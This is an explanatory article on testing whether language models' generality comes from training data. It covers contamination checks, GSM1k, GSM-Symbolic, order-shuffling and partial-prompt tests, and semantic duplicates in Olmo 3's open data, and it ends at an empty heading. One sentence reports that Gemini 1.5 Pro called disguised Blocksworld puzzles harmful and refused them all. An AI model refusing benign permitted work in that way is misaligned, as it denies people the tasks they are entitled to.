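# Testing whether language model generality comes from the model or from its training data

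## What the question means and what a test must hold fixed

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Large language models translate, write software, take exams and prove theorems, although nobody wrote a separate program for any of these tasks. There are two broad explanations for this range. Training may have produced something that can work out problems new to it, or the training text may be so large that it contains something similar to almost any task a person thinks of, which the model draws on. Either explanation would lead to high scores on ordinary tests, so researchers have had to build more unusual tests to distinguish between them.

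### Training, and learning without training

A model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set at random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs a huge corpus of text through the network. The network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Post-training then uses example answers, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning (reward for good outputs) to turn a program that continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems.

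Most companies don't publish the sizes of these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its open model family used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for "midtraining" on text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and another 50 or 100 billion of long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts about 45 billion tokens of post-training, less than one percent of the pretraining total. The difference in time is smaller. For the 32-billion-weight version, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The stages also overlap in content, because the midtraining mix deliberately contains instructions and worked reasoning. A "base" model, one without post-training, may still have been trained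 on many exercises.

Reinforcement learning complicates the idea of having "seen" a solution. As Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Position*, a so-called reasoning model writes intermediate tokens and then an answer, an outside checker marks the answer, and the weights shift towards outputs that end correctly. The developer supplies the problems and the checker, but the solutions come from the model's own attempts.

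In-context learning is when a trained model picks up a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, relied on it when they gave models planning puzzles. Each prompt contained a formal description of the puzzle's objects and permitted actions, the task to solve, and two solved tasks from other puzzles.

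### Four ways to get an answer right

Blocksworld, one of those puzzles, shows how a score can be ambiguous. Blocks stand in stacks on a table, and the solver moves one block at a time to reach a given arrangement. Suppose a model prints a valid plan.

A model that solves a block-stacking puzzle may have recalled it, because the same puzzle and its solution appeared on a web page in the training data. It may have used a close equivalent, such as a puzzle about crates with the same moves in the same order. This is called a semantic duplicate, meaning that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The model may also have recombined parts it had learned. One well-known method is to put every block on the table and build up from there. Corrêa and colleagues often found this method in the reasoning text of Google's Gemini models, and a model could apply it to an arrangement of 400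 blocks that no text contains. Or the model may have learned a rule that appeared only in the prompt, for instance that red blocks may never rest on blue ones, and planned around it.

Recall and the use of a close equivalent are data-derived competence, since training examples explain the success. Acquiring a rule at the time of use is the clearest case of de novo generalization, meaning success on a task whose rule or solution was absent from training. Most of the disagreement is about recombination, where the parts came from the data but the assembly did not. How much credit the assembly deserves depends on how far the new case is from the old ones. Nobody has an exact way to measure that distance, but *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offers a rough scale. It distinguishes local generalization (new examples of a known task) from broad generalization (a wide category of tasks,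 including situations the system's makers could not foresee) and extreme generalization (entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones).

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) compares the difficulty to an old job-interview question, "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a good answer now mostly confirms that the candidate has studied the question banks. Language models are like very well-prepared candidates, and their training corpora have expanded by a factor of thousands since 2020, according to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026).

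### What "from the model" can mean

An untrained network has random weights and produces random output, so in a trivial sense every ability of a trained model comes from data. Asking whether an ability "originates in the model" therefore means asking one of two narrower questions.

One question is whether training produces abilities that no example showed. A network that has seen a few million sums and can then add any pair of numbers correctly has gained such an ability, even if it never learns anything again. The other question is whether the trained model can learn a new rule from a description or a few examples in its prompt. The answers can differ, since the adding network might fail at any rule stated in words. A model that is good at learning new rules might have gained that ability from millions of instructions in its post-training data, each paired with an answer that follows it.

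Chollet adds that a test must also consider what the developer has seen. He separates "system-centric" generalization, to situations the system has not met, from "developer-aware" generalization, to situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. A program whose developer studied the test and built in useful tricks can meet the system-centric standard but fail the developer-aware one. Developers of language models exert this influence largely by choosing post-training problems, which outsiders rarely see.

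Much of the current argument about training concerns reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys both sides. Some experiments use pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, and find that the base model catches up with the version trained with reinforcement learning once k is large. That implies reinforcement learning only uncovered abilities the base model already had. However, with enough attempts a model can also reach a short answer by luck, which weakens this evidence. In other experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning found solutions that the base model did not produce.

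*Select and Improve* (2026) gives evidence from a small controlled experiment that reinforcement learning uncovers abilities a model already has. Its models had learned more than one style of reasoning before reinforcement learning on two kinds of problem, mixed 50-50, 75-25 or 90-10. Accuracy became nearly perfect in all three mixtures, and the share of one reasoning style closely matched the share of problems that suited it. Reinforcement learning had taught the models which of their existing styles to use for each problem. If the same holds for large models, their styles must also have come from earlier training, and a test would still have to determine whether they copied those styles from the data or arrived at them by generalizing.

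### The positions

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but training text contains only the forms, so a model trained on it has no access to meaning and readers supply the coherence they find in its output. On their account, the model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by how such forms tend to combine. They wrote about models such as BERT and GPT-3. Their thesis is more about meaning than scores, and they allow that a model might manipulate form well enough to pass tests of understanding, so a good result on an unfamiliar task does not directly refute them. Such a result does bear on a bolder claim that people often attach to the phrase, which Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) call the strong stochastic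 parrot hypothesis in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. This hypothesis is that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, are enough to explain what models do.

Kambhampati calls what language models do "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns the stored record exactly, a language model in his account rebuilds a probable continuation word by word, so it can produce new text but isn't guaranteed to reproduce existing text. He holds that reasoning requires a principled procedure, often a computationally hard search, and that a shortcut that usually works counts only if the system can establish that it is right. His main evidence was that GPT-4 solved about 30% of Blocksworld tasks, but its performance collapsed when his group disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that makes no difference to ordinary planning software.

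His view has since changed somewhat. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, still calls the older models "approximate retrievers" but calls o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, an "approximate reasoner". In their later paper, Kambhampati and colleagues describe post-training as compiling the checker's signal into the weights. It is not obvious whether a model trained this way still only retrieves. In 2024 he had dismissed fine-tuning on solved plans as turning planning into retrieval, so the newer models are hard to classify under the original distinction.

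Chollet objects to using skill as evidence at all. He argues that experimenters can produce any level of skill by giving a system unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system generalizes. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its priors (what it starts with), its experience, and the difficulty of the generalization involved. If two systems start with the same priors and reach the same skill, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Under Chollet's definition, a model could also learn thoroughly general procedures and still rank low because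 it needed trillions of tokens to learn them.

The opposing view is that prediction at sufficient scale forces a model to learn general procedures. Zimmerman and colleagues offer a version of it, suggesting that abstractions emerge because they are "useful compressions" for prediction. The relative sizes of models and their training data lend this some support. Olmo 3's pretraining text comes to about 23.7 terabytes, while the weights of its 7-billion-weight version, at two bytes each, fill about 14 gigabytes, some 1,700 times less. The model cannot store the text, and a method for addition takes less room than a list of sums. But compression doesn't show that the model has learned general procedures. Kambhampati also denies that models store text verbatim, and a compressed memory could consist of many narrow shortcuts with no general method among them. An experiment can distinguish the two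 views by measuring how the model performs on cases unlike those in its training data.

### Measuring the gap

The experiments vary a great deal in their material but share one subtraction:

gap = accuracy on familiar items − accuracy on matched unfamiliar items

"Matched" means that the two sets differ only in familiarity. Accuracy should drop on the unfamiliar set if the model depends on having seen the items or similar ones in training, and hold if it applies a general procedure. Accuracy on the unfamiliar set matters as much as the gap between the sets, since familiarity cannot account for it.

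Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 familiar questions correctly and 78 of 100 unfamiliar ones. The gap is 12 percentage points, but another hundred questions of each kind would give a somewhat different figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for estimating this uncertainty. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.0 points for the familiar set and 4.1 for the unfamiliar one. The standard error of the difference is √(3.0² + 4.1²), or about 5.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured gap, so the true gap plausibly lies between 2 and 22 points. This interval excludes zero, so the result is enough to say that familiarity helped, but the interval is far too wide to show how much.

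If every unfamiliar question is a rewrite of a familiar one, the experimenter can make the estimate more precise by taking the difference within each pair, which removes the variation in difficulty that the two versions share. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores, the standard error in the example falls to about 3.7 points and the interval narrows to roughly 5 to 19. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about comparing two models on the same questions. However, several variants of one problem are not independent questions, and Miller found that accounting for such clusters could triple the standard error on a real benchmark.

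Disguised planning puzzles are an example of the subtraction. In both studies below, the experimenters replaced the meaningful names in each task but kept its logical structure the same.

| Model | Source | Plain names | Disguised names | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Valmeekam and colleagues | 62.6% of 600 | 0.8% | 61.8 |
| o1-preview | Valmeekam and colleagues | 97.8% of 600 | 52.8% | 45.0 |
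| GPT-5 | Corrêa and colleagues | 205 of 360 | 152 of 360 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Corrêa and colleagues | 245 of 360 | 231 of 360 | 3.9 |

The rows from different studies are not directly comparable, because Valmeekam and colleagues used three to five blocks, while Corrêa and colleagues used eight kinds of puzzle, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Within the newer study, Miller's unpaired formula gives an interval of about 7 to 22 points for GPT-5's gap. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model working without tools, the interval is about −3 to 11, which includes zero.

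### Three faults

Before reading a performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task as dependence on training data, a test must rule out other causes of error. The unfamiliar version may be inherently harder, or the model may misunderstand the instruction. Either problem widens the gap and makes the model look more dependent on its data than it is. Some supposedly unfamiliar items may also have leaked into the training data, which narrows the gap. These errors can cancel, so a small gap needs as much checking as a large one.

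The planning studies control for difficulty unusually well. Conventional planning programs solve the plain and disguised tasks equally well, so the two versions are equally hard in the formal sense. The disguised version may still be harder for a language model, which has to keep track of random strings instead of words like "truck" and "Paris". Gemini 3.1 Pro produced far more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536. Some of the points it lost could therefore reflect the extra work of tracking the strings.

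A model may refuse a task because it misunderstands it. Gemini 1.5 Pro called the disguised Blocksworld tasks harmful and would not attempt any of them. Valmeekam and colleagues left its entry blank, since a zero would have wrongly counted the refusals as failed plans. Mistakes in format are less obvious than refusals, but they can also affect scores. Because o1-preview did not always write its plans in the required form, the researchers had another model translate the plans before marking them.

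Leaks of test problems into training data are the hardest to exclude. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. The developers had tried to filter out such overlaps, and have since corrected the error. Disguised versions of a test can also leak. Valmeekam and colleagues worried that their published disguise might have entered training data, so they made a new one from random strings, and o1-preview's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%. But they also changed the prompt format, so the drop can't be attributed to a leak alone.

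Gemini's reasoning text was visible, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether the model recognized the disguised puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognized four of the eight from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never recognized the other four. The disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 for the puzzles it recognized and from 141 to 134 for those it did not. If recognition had helped, the drop should have been larger for the unrecognized puzzles.

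## Grade-school mathematics problems written afresh

The simplest way to get an unfamiliar test set that matches a familiar one is to hire people to write new questions of the same kind. School word problems suit this well, since each has one numerical answer and writing them takes no special training. The standard collection is GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021 with 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. Most take a few steps of basic arithmetic. In one, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. By June 2024 the best models were getting more than 95% right, but the test questions had been public for about three years.

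### A newly written twin

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had annotators at the data company Scale AI write a second test, GSM1k. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new problem that took as many, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers disagreed. After these checks and a final audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with bigger numbers. It kept the final 1,205 private.

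A drop on GSM1k would mean little if GSM1k were harder, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the difficulty of the two sets. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a set of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier. The team also ran two models that predate GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. This is weak evidence, at least for GPT-2 XL, which solved too few problems (0.9% and 0.7%) to show which set is harder. Llama 2 70B provides better evidence because it solved about 55% of each set.

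The table gives some of the results, which date from mid-2024. The last column comes from a second run with a different prompt.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
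| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

With more than 1,200 questions in each set, the standard error of a drop in score is about two points for a model that scores near 50% and about one point for one near 90%. The largest drops are therefore much larger than chance would likely produce. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the pattern across model families. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did better on the old questions than on the new ones, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did almost as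 well on the new questions as on the old ones.

Individual figures are less reliable because they depend on the prompt. The standard prompt contained five solved problems from GSM8K's own training set, while the second prompt used examples from elsewhere. Switching to the second prompt alone eliminated Phi-3-medium's drop and gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a drop of 3.5 points.

If the drops came from leaked questions, the models with the largest drops should also be the most likely to generate GSM8K text. For each GSM8K test question, Zhang and colleagues summed the log probabilities a model assigned to the question's tokens and divided by the question's length in characters. They found a weak but statistically significant rank correlation between this measure and the size of the drop (0.36, p = 0.03). Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest score on this measure and its instruction-tuned version the highest,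 yet their drops were nearly the same. The Llemma models assigned high probability to the questions, and their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training text, but they showed hardly any drop.

By contrast, Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with further training in mathematics, had a large drop even though it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model, which graded individual reasoning steps during training, exposed Math-Shepherd to the GSM8K solutions without the questions. Even without a leak, developers can fit a model to a test by collecting training data that resembles it or by releasing whichever version scores best on it.

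The strongest models may have shown no drop because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic problems that having seen the test gave them no advantage. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone. Even the models with clear drops mostly solved new problems about as well as old ones. Phi-2, for example, scored almost nine tenths as high on the new problems as on the old.

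### Fifty versions of one question

Writing new problems by hand is slow, and the new questions don't match up one-to-one with the old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) avoids both drawbacks by using templates. The team, mostly at Apple, took 100 GSM8K test questions and replaced the names and numbers in each with variables. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number of apples. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. The team ran these tests on 25 models.

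Most models did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% on the 100 original questions to an average of 79.1%, and Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%. The scores of GPT-4o (95% to 94.9%) and Llama 3 8B Instruct (74% to 74.6%) barely changed. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the 50 tests, and Gemma 2 9B's best was more than 12 points above its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

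In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to the statistics in Mirzadeh and colleagues' original analysis. That analysis treated each model's score on the 100 old questions as exact and tested whether the 50 new scores differed from it. But a score of 87 out of 100 has a standard error of 3.4 points, which a test comparing two samples has to account for. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in a later version of their paper that their results are not significant under these assumptions.

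The variation between tests is no more informative, because it is smaller than chance alone would produce. If a model had an independent 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that coin tosses are the wrong comparison, because someone who understands a grade-school problem should solve every version of it. A model that answers the original correctly should therefore answer the variants correctly with a probability close to 1, and Gemma 2 9B fell short. This is a fair standard for reliability, but a model could miss it without copying if it used a general method and occasionally slipped. Some slips were in the arithmetic, since the templates produced more three-digit numbers than the originals. Gemma got 98.9% of its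 individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a four-step problem, that difference would account for a little over two of the eight points it lost.

The team's other experiment added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer, and accuracy fell by far more than sampling error could explain. In one problem Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.1%, Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%, and o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, from 92.7% to 77.4%. Many models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting clause.

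As Mirzadeh and colleagues argue, models seem to have learned from their training data to use every number, because in ordinary school problems every number has a use. But the clause also makes the task harder, because a solver now has to decide which facts matter. Some of the problems are arguably ambiguous too. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. The drop therefore reflects both reliance on familiar patterns and extra difficulty. All 25 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models perform.

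### Finding a leak without the training data

Researchers using GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic infer from a drop in accuracy that test problems leaked into the training data. Two other methods check the model's probabilities or its output for traces of the test itself, so they work even when the developer keeps the training data secret.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions to test whether a model was trained on them. That order is usually arbitrary, so a model would not be expected to assign the published order a higher probability than any other unless it trained on the benchmark file and partly memorized which question follows which.

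The test computes the probability a model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random shuffles. If k of the shuffles turn out more probable than the published order, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, all less probable than the original, p is 1/100, the chance that an arbitrary order would rank first out of 100. With m shuffles, p can never fall below 1/(m + 1), so strong evidence would take millions of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into 50 blocks, measure in each block how much more probable the published order is than the average shuffle, and test whether the mean difference is above zero.

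To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text containing ten planted test sets, each repeated between one and 100 times. The method detected every set with ten or more copies, in some cases with p-values too small for the computer to represent. It missed all the sets that appeared once. In further runs, it began to detect sets at around four copies.

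They then checked five public models against eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. For GSM8K the p-values ranged from 0.51 to 0.98, with no sign of contamination in Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. That fits the small drops of 2.5 and 2.7 points that the two models later showed on GSM1k. The lowest p-value on any benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a science test, which is borderline given about 40 comparisons. But a high p-value does not rule out contamination. The method detects only a file that the model was trained on word for word and in order, so it would miss questions that a developer shuffled before training.

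The partial-prompt test is cruder and doesn't depend on order. The experimenter gives a model the first part of a question and lets it continue. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the test to Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They used MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, one of which begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the question, including the number 2²⁴, and solved it.

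Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. With only 40% of the text, the Qwen model answered 41.2% correctly. Mathematical skill can't explain this accuracy, because the missing text usually contains information needed to find the answer.

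Newer questions serve as a control. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, the same model completed none and answered 2%. The AIME, an annual American contest, allows a closer comparison because its format is steady. When Wu and colleagues showed the model the first 60% of each problem, it completed 20% of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones, though these figures are rough because there are only 30 questions a year.

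The leak mattered because researchers had been using Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 to study reinforcement learning. Several groups had reported that Qwen's score rose even when the rewards were random or wrong, which seemed to mean that almost any training could bring out hidden mathematical ability. Wu and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to memorization instead. The training algorithm limits how far one update can move a token's probability, for instance to 20% either way. If a token already has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above 1, so only the lower limit takes effect. On balance, random rewards therefore make likely tokens even more likely, and for a memorized problem those tokens give the right answer.

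To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of one to 20 steps, which the model could not have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these expressions and tested it on 300 others, first using five-step expressions and then, in a separate run, ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it beat the untrained version's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

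The generated problems are clean, but they are not a matched control for MATH-500. Long calculations differ from competition problems, and Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for close answers, where the usual method gives one or zero. Fresh competition problems would have made a closer comparison. Wu and colleagues also point out that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the prompt format, since it scored much better before any training when they left out the chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's). However, the partial-prompt results don't depend on the arithmetic problems, and they are enough to make MATH-500 a poor test for this model.

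### Contests newer than the model

Annual competitions provide new problems that experts have already checked and no one has to commission. *MathArena* (2025) made a routine of testing models on these problems, running more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven contests held in 2025. Its results showed substantial progress on the new problems and confirmed that leaks had affected scores on older benchmarks.

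Progress on the hardest school contests has been especially fast. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues reported in *Proof or Bluff?* that most of the reasoning models they tried earned less than 5% of the marks on that year's US olympiad, which requires full proofs. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad for solving five of the six problems. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored full marks on that year's problems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

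Leaked questions can't explain this, because each year's problems were new. Much of it may well come from training, since developers can give models many earlier olympiad problems and reward correct solutions. Even a recent contest problem may be a reworded version of an older one, and a new one stays new only until the next model's training data includes it.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

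By late 2026 the best models solved most fresh problems at the level of GSM8K, so a single score on such problems no longer separated them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) instead measures how consistently models answer simple questions. Its 544 prompts, some with images, come in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model is shown a row of coffee mugs and must count those with no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

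The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, and in every problem family they could produce a right answer within four attempts. On the strict measure, which required correct answers across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 points lower on the strict measure than on the lenient one.

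This is close to the standard that Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed in their reply to critics, under which a model that understands a question gets every version of it right. But much of the drop comes from requiring all four answers to be right. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will give four right answers in a row only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. A score of 86% is therefore not evidence that the models can solve one version of a question but not the next.

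The exam is also not a fair sample of easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly for "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure would surprise people. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Miscounting mugs in a picture is a real weakness, but it has little bearing on whether a model's reasoning about text depends on having seen similar text.

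### Why a new question can still be a familiar one

A model can't have memorized the answer to a question that did not exist during its training, so correct answers to such questions rule out the simplest version of the data explanation, in which models score well because they have memorized the answers. In 2024, GPT-4 solved 92.3% of GSM1k problems that its developer had never seen. Given these results, its true drop from GSM8K is very unlikely to have been more than a percentage point.

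GSM1k leaves open how the model learned what to do. In one problem, Marge earns $15 an hour for 30 hours a week, and the question is how many weeks she needs to buy a $3,600 car. The problem was new to every model, but web training data contains many examples of people saving up for things, each solved by dividing the price by the weekly income. GSM8K's public training set alone contains thousands of worked problems in the same style. In Chollet's terms, solving Marge's problem is local generalization, which means handling new examples of a known task.

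Better-written problems can't fix this, because the comparison is fair only if the new problems resemble the originals. If they were of an unfamiliar type, a drop in scores could come from their difficulty.

A small experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues suggests that familiarity with a type of problem can be very narrow. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 template problems that had one more clause than the originals. The model got slightly better at new problems with one extra clause and worse at problems with two. A model with such a narrow skill would show no drop on GSM1k, because the new problems there have the same number of steps as the old ones. To expose the narrowness, an experimenter has to change something that the old problems had in common, such as the rules of arithmetic.

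## Searching an open training corpus for reworded test questions

Searching the training data is the most direct way to check whether it contains a close equivalent of a new problem, such as one in GSM1k, but most developers keep their data private. Researchers can try to infer from a finished model which texts it was trained on, but this is easy to get wrong. *WildTrace* (2026) tested one such method on mathematics problems and general questions, none of which had been in the training data. The method's scores still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. If a researcher had mistakenly believed that one group was training data, the method would have seemed to work, when it had only picked up the difference in subject.

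Olmo 3 avoids this problem because Ettinger and colleagues published the data for every stage of its training. Other researchers now use the Olmo models to check their detection methods. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested a new detector on problems that Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 were known to have trained on. All four of its measures flagged Olmo 3 with high confidence, but two gave noticeably lower confidence for Olmo 2.

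### How the search works

In a study released in February 2026 and revised that November, Spiesberger and colleagues searched the open data for semantic duplicates of test questions. They searched all the post-training data of Olmo 3 Instruct, which includes about two million prompts with example answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. They also searched 1% of the pretraining and midtraining text, sampled so that each source kept its share. In total, they compared each test question with about 350 million texts.

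An embedding model turned every text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity helps identify duplicate tasks but isn't enough to confirm them. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8. The team therefore had another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, judge the closest candidates for each question. A pair counted as a duplicate if the two tasks were the same or the test task was a special case of the training task, but not if the training task covered only part of the test task.

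One match is to a question from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises for beginners. The question asks for a function "to flatten a given nested list structure", which means turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain one. Olmo 3's post-training data contains a request for a function that takes a nested list of integers and returns the integers in order, so that [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists that it still has to unpack, while the solution in the training data calls itself on each inner list. The two items share little wording and their code works differently, but a model that has learned to solve one can solve the other.

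### How much the search found

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP test question and for about 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. They found none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries.

To check the judge, the team hand-labeled 23 pairs of each type for CodeForces and 20 of most types for MBPP, then ran the judge ten times on each pair. On CodeForces, the judge missed about 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, but wrongly accepted only about 4% of the pairs in which the training problem was too narrow. The team concludes that its estimates are, if anything, too low.

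This is convincing for the number of duplicate pairs, but less so for the share of test problems with at least one duplicate. The judge checks 100 candidates per problem, so if it accepted 1% of unrelated pairs at random, it would find a false duplicate for 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of problems that had none. It accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs, but 23 pairs are too few to rule out a 1% error rate, and on MBPP it accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. A second grading pass over selected matches may have caught some of these errors. Counting only the nearest match in each dataset is safer because it gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. By that count, 90% of MBPP questions had a duplicate, compared with 28% of CodeForces problems.

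"Duplicate" also covers a wide range of cases. The team again used a language model, this time to sort 2,350 of the pairs by type. Near-verbatim copies made up 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs and 2.2% of the MBPP pairs. Paraphrases in the same language made up another 9.9% and 19.3%, respectively. Some MBPP matches were translations, such as a C function for the volume of a sphere, or a Chinese comment followed by a line of Python that sorts a dictionary. The largest group, 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, paired different problems that the same algorithm solves.

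In some of these pairs, the solver still has to do substantial work. One MBPP question asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same well-known algorithm solves both, but the solver must first see that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1. The criterion in the final grading prompt for duplicates was loose enough to allow for this, since a training problem only had to give "significant algorithmic insight" into a major part of the test problem, not a full solution.

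### Why the usual filters miss them

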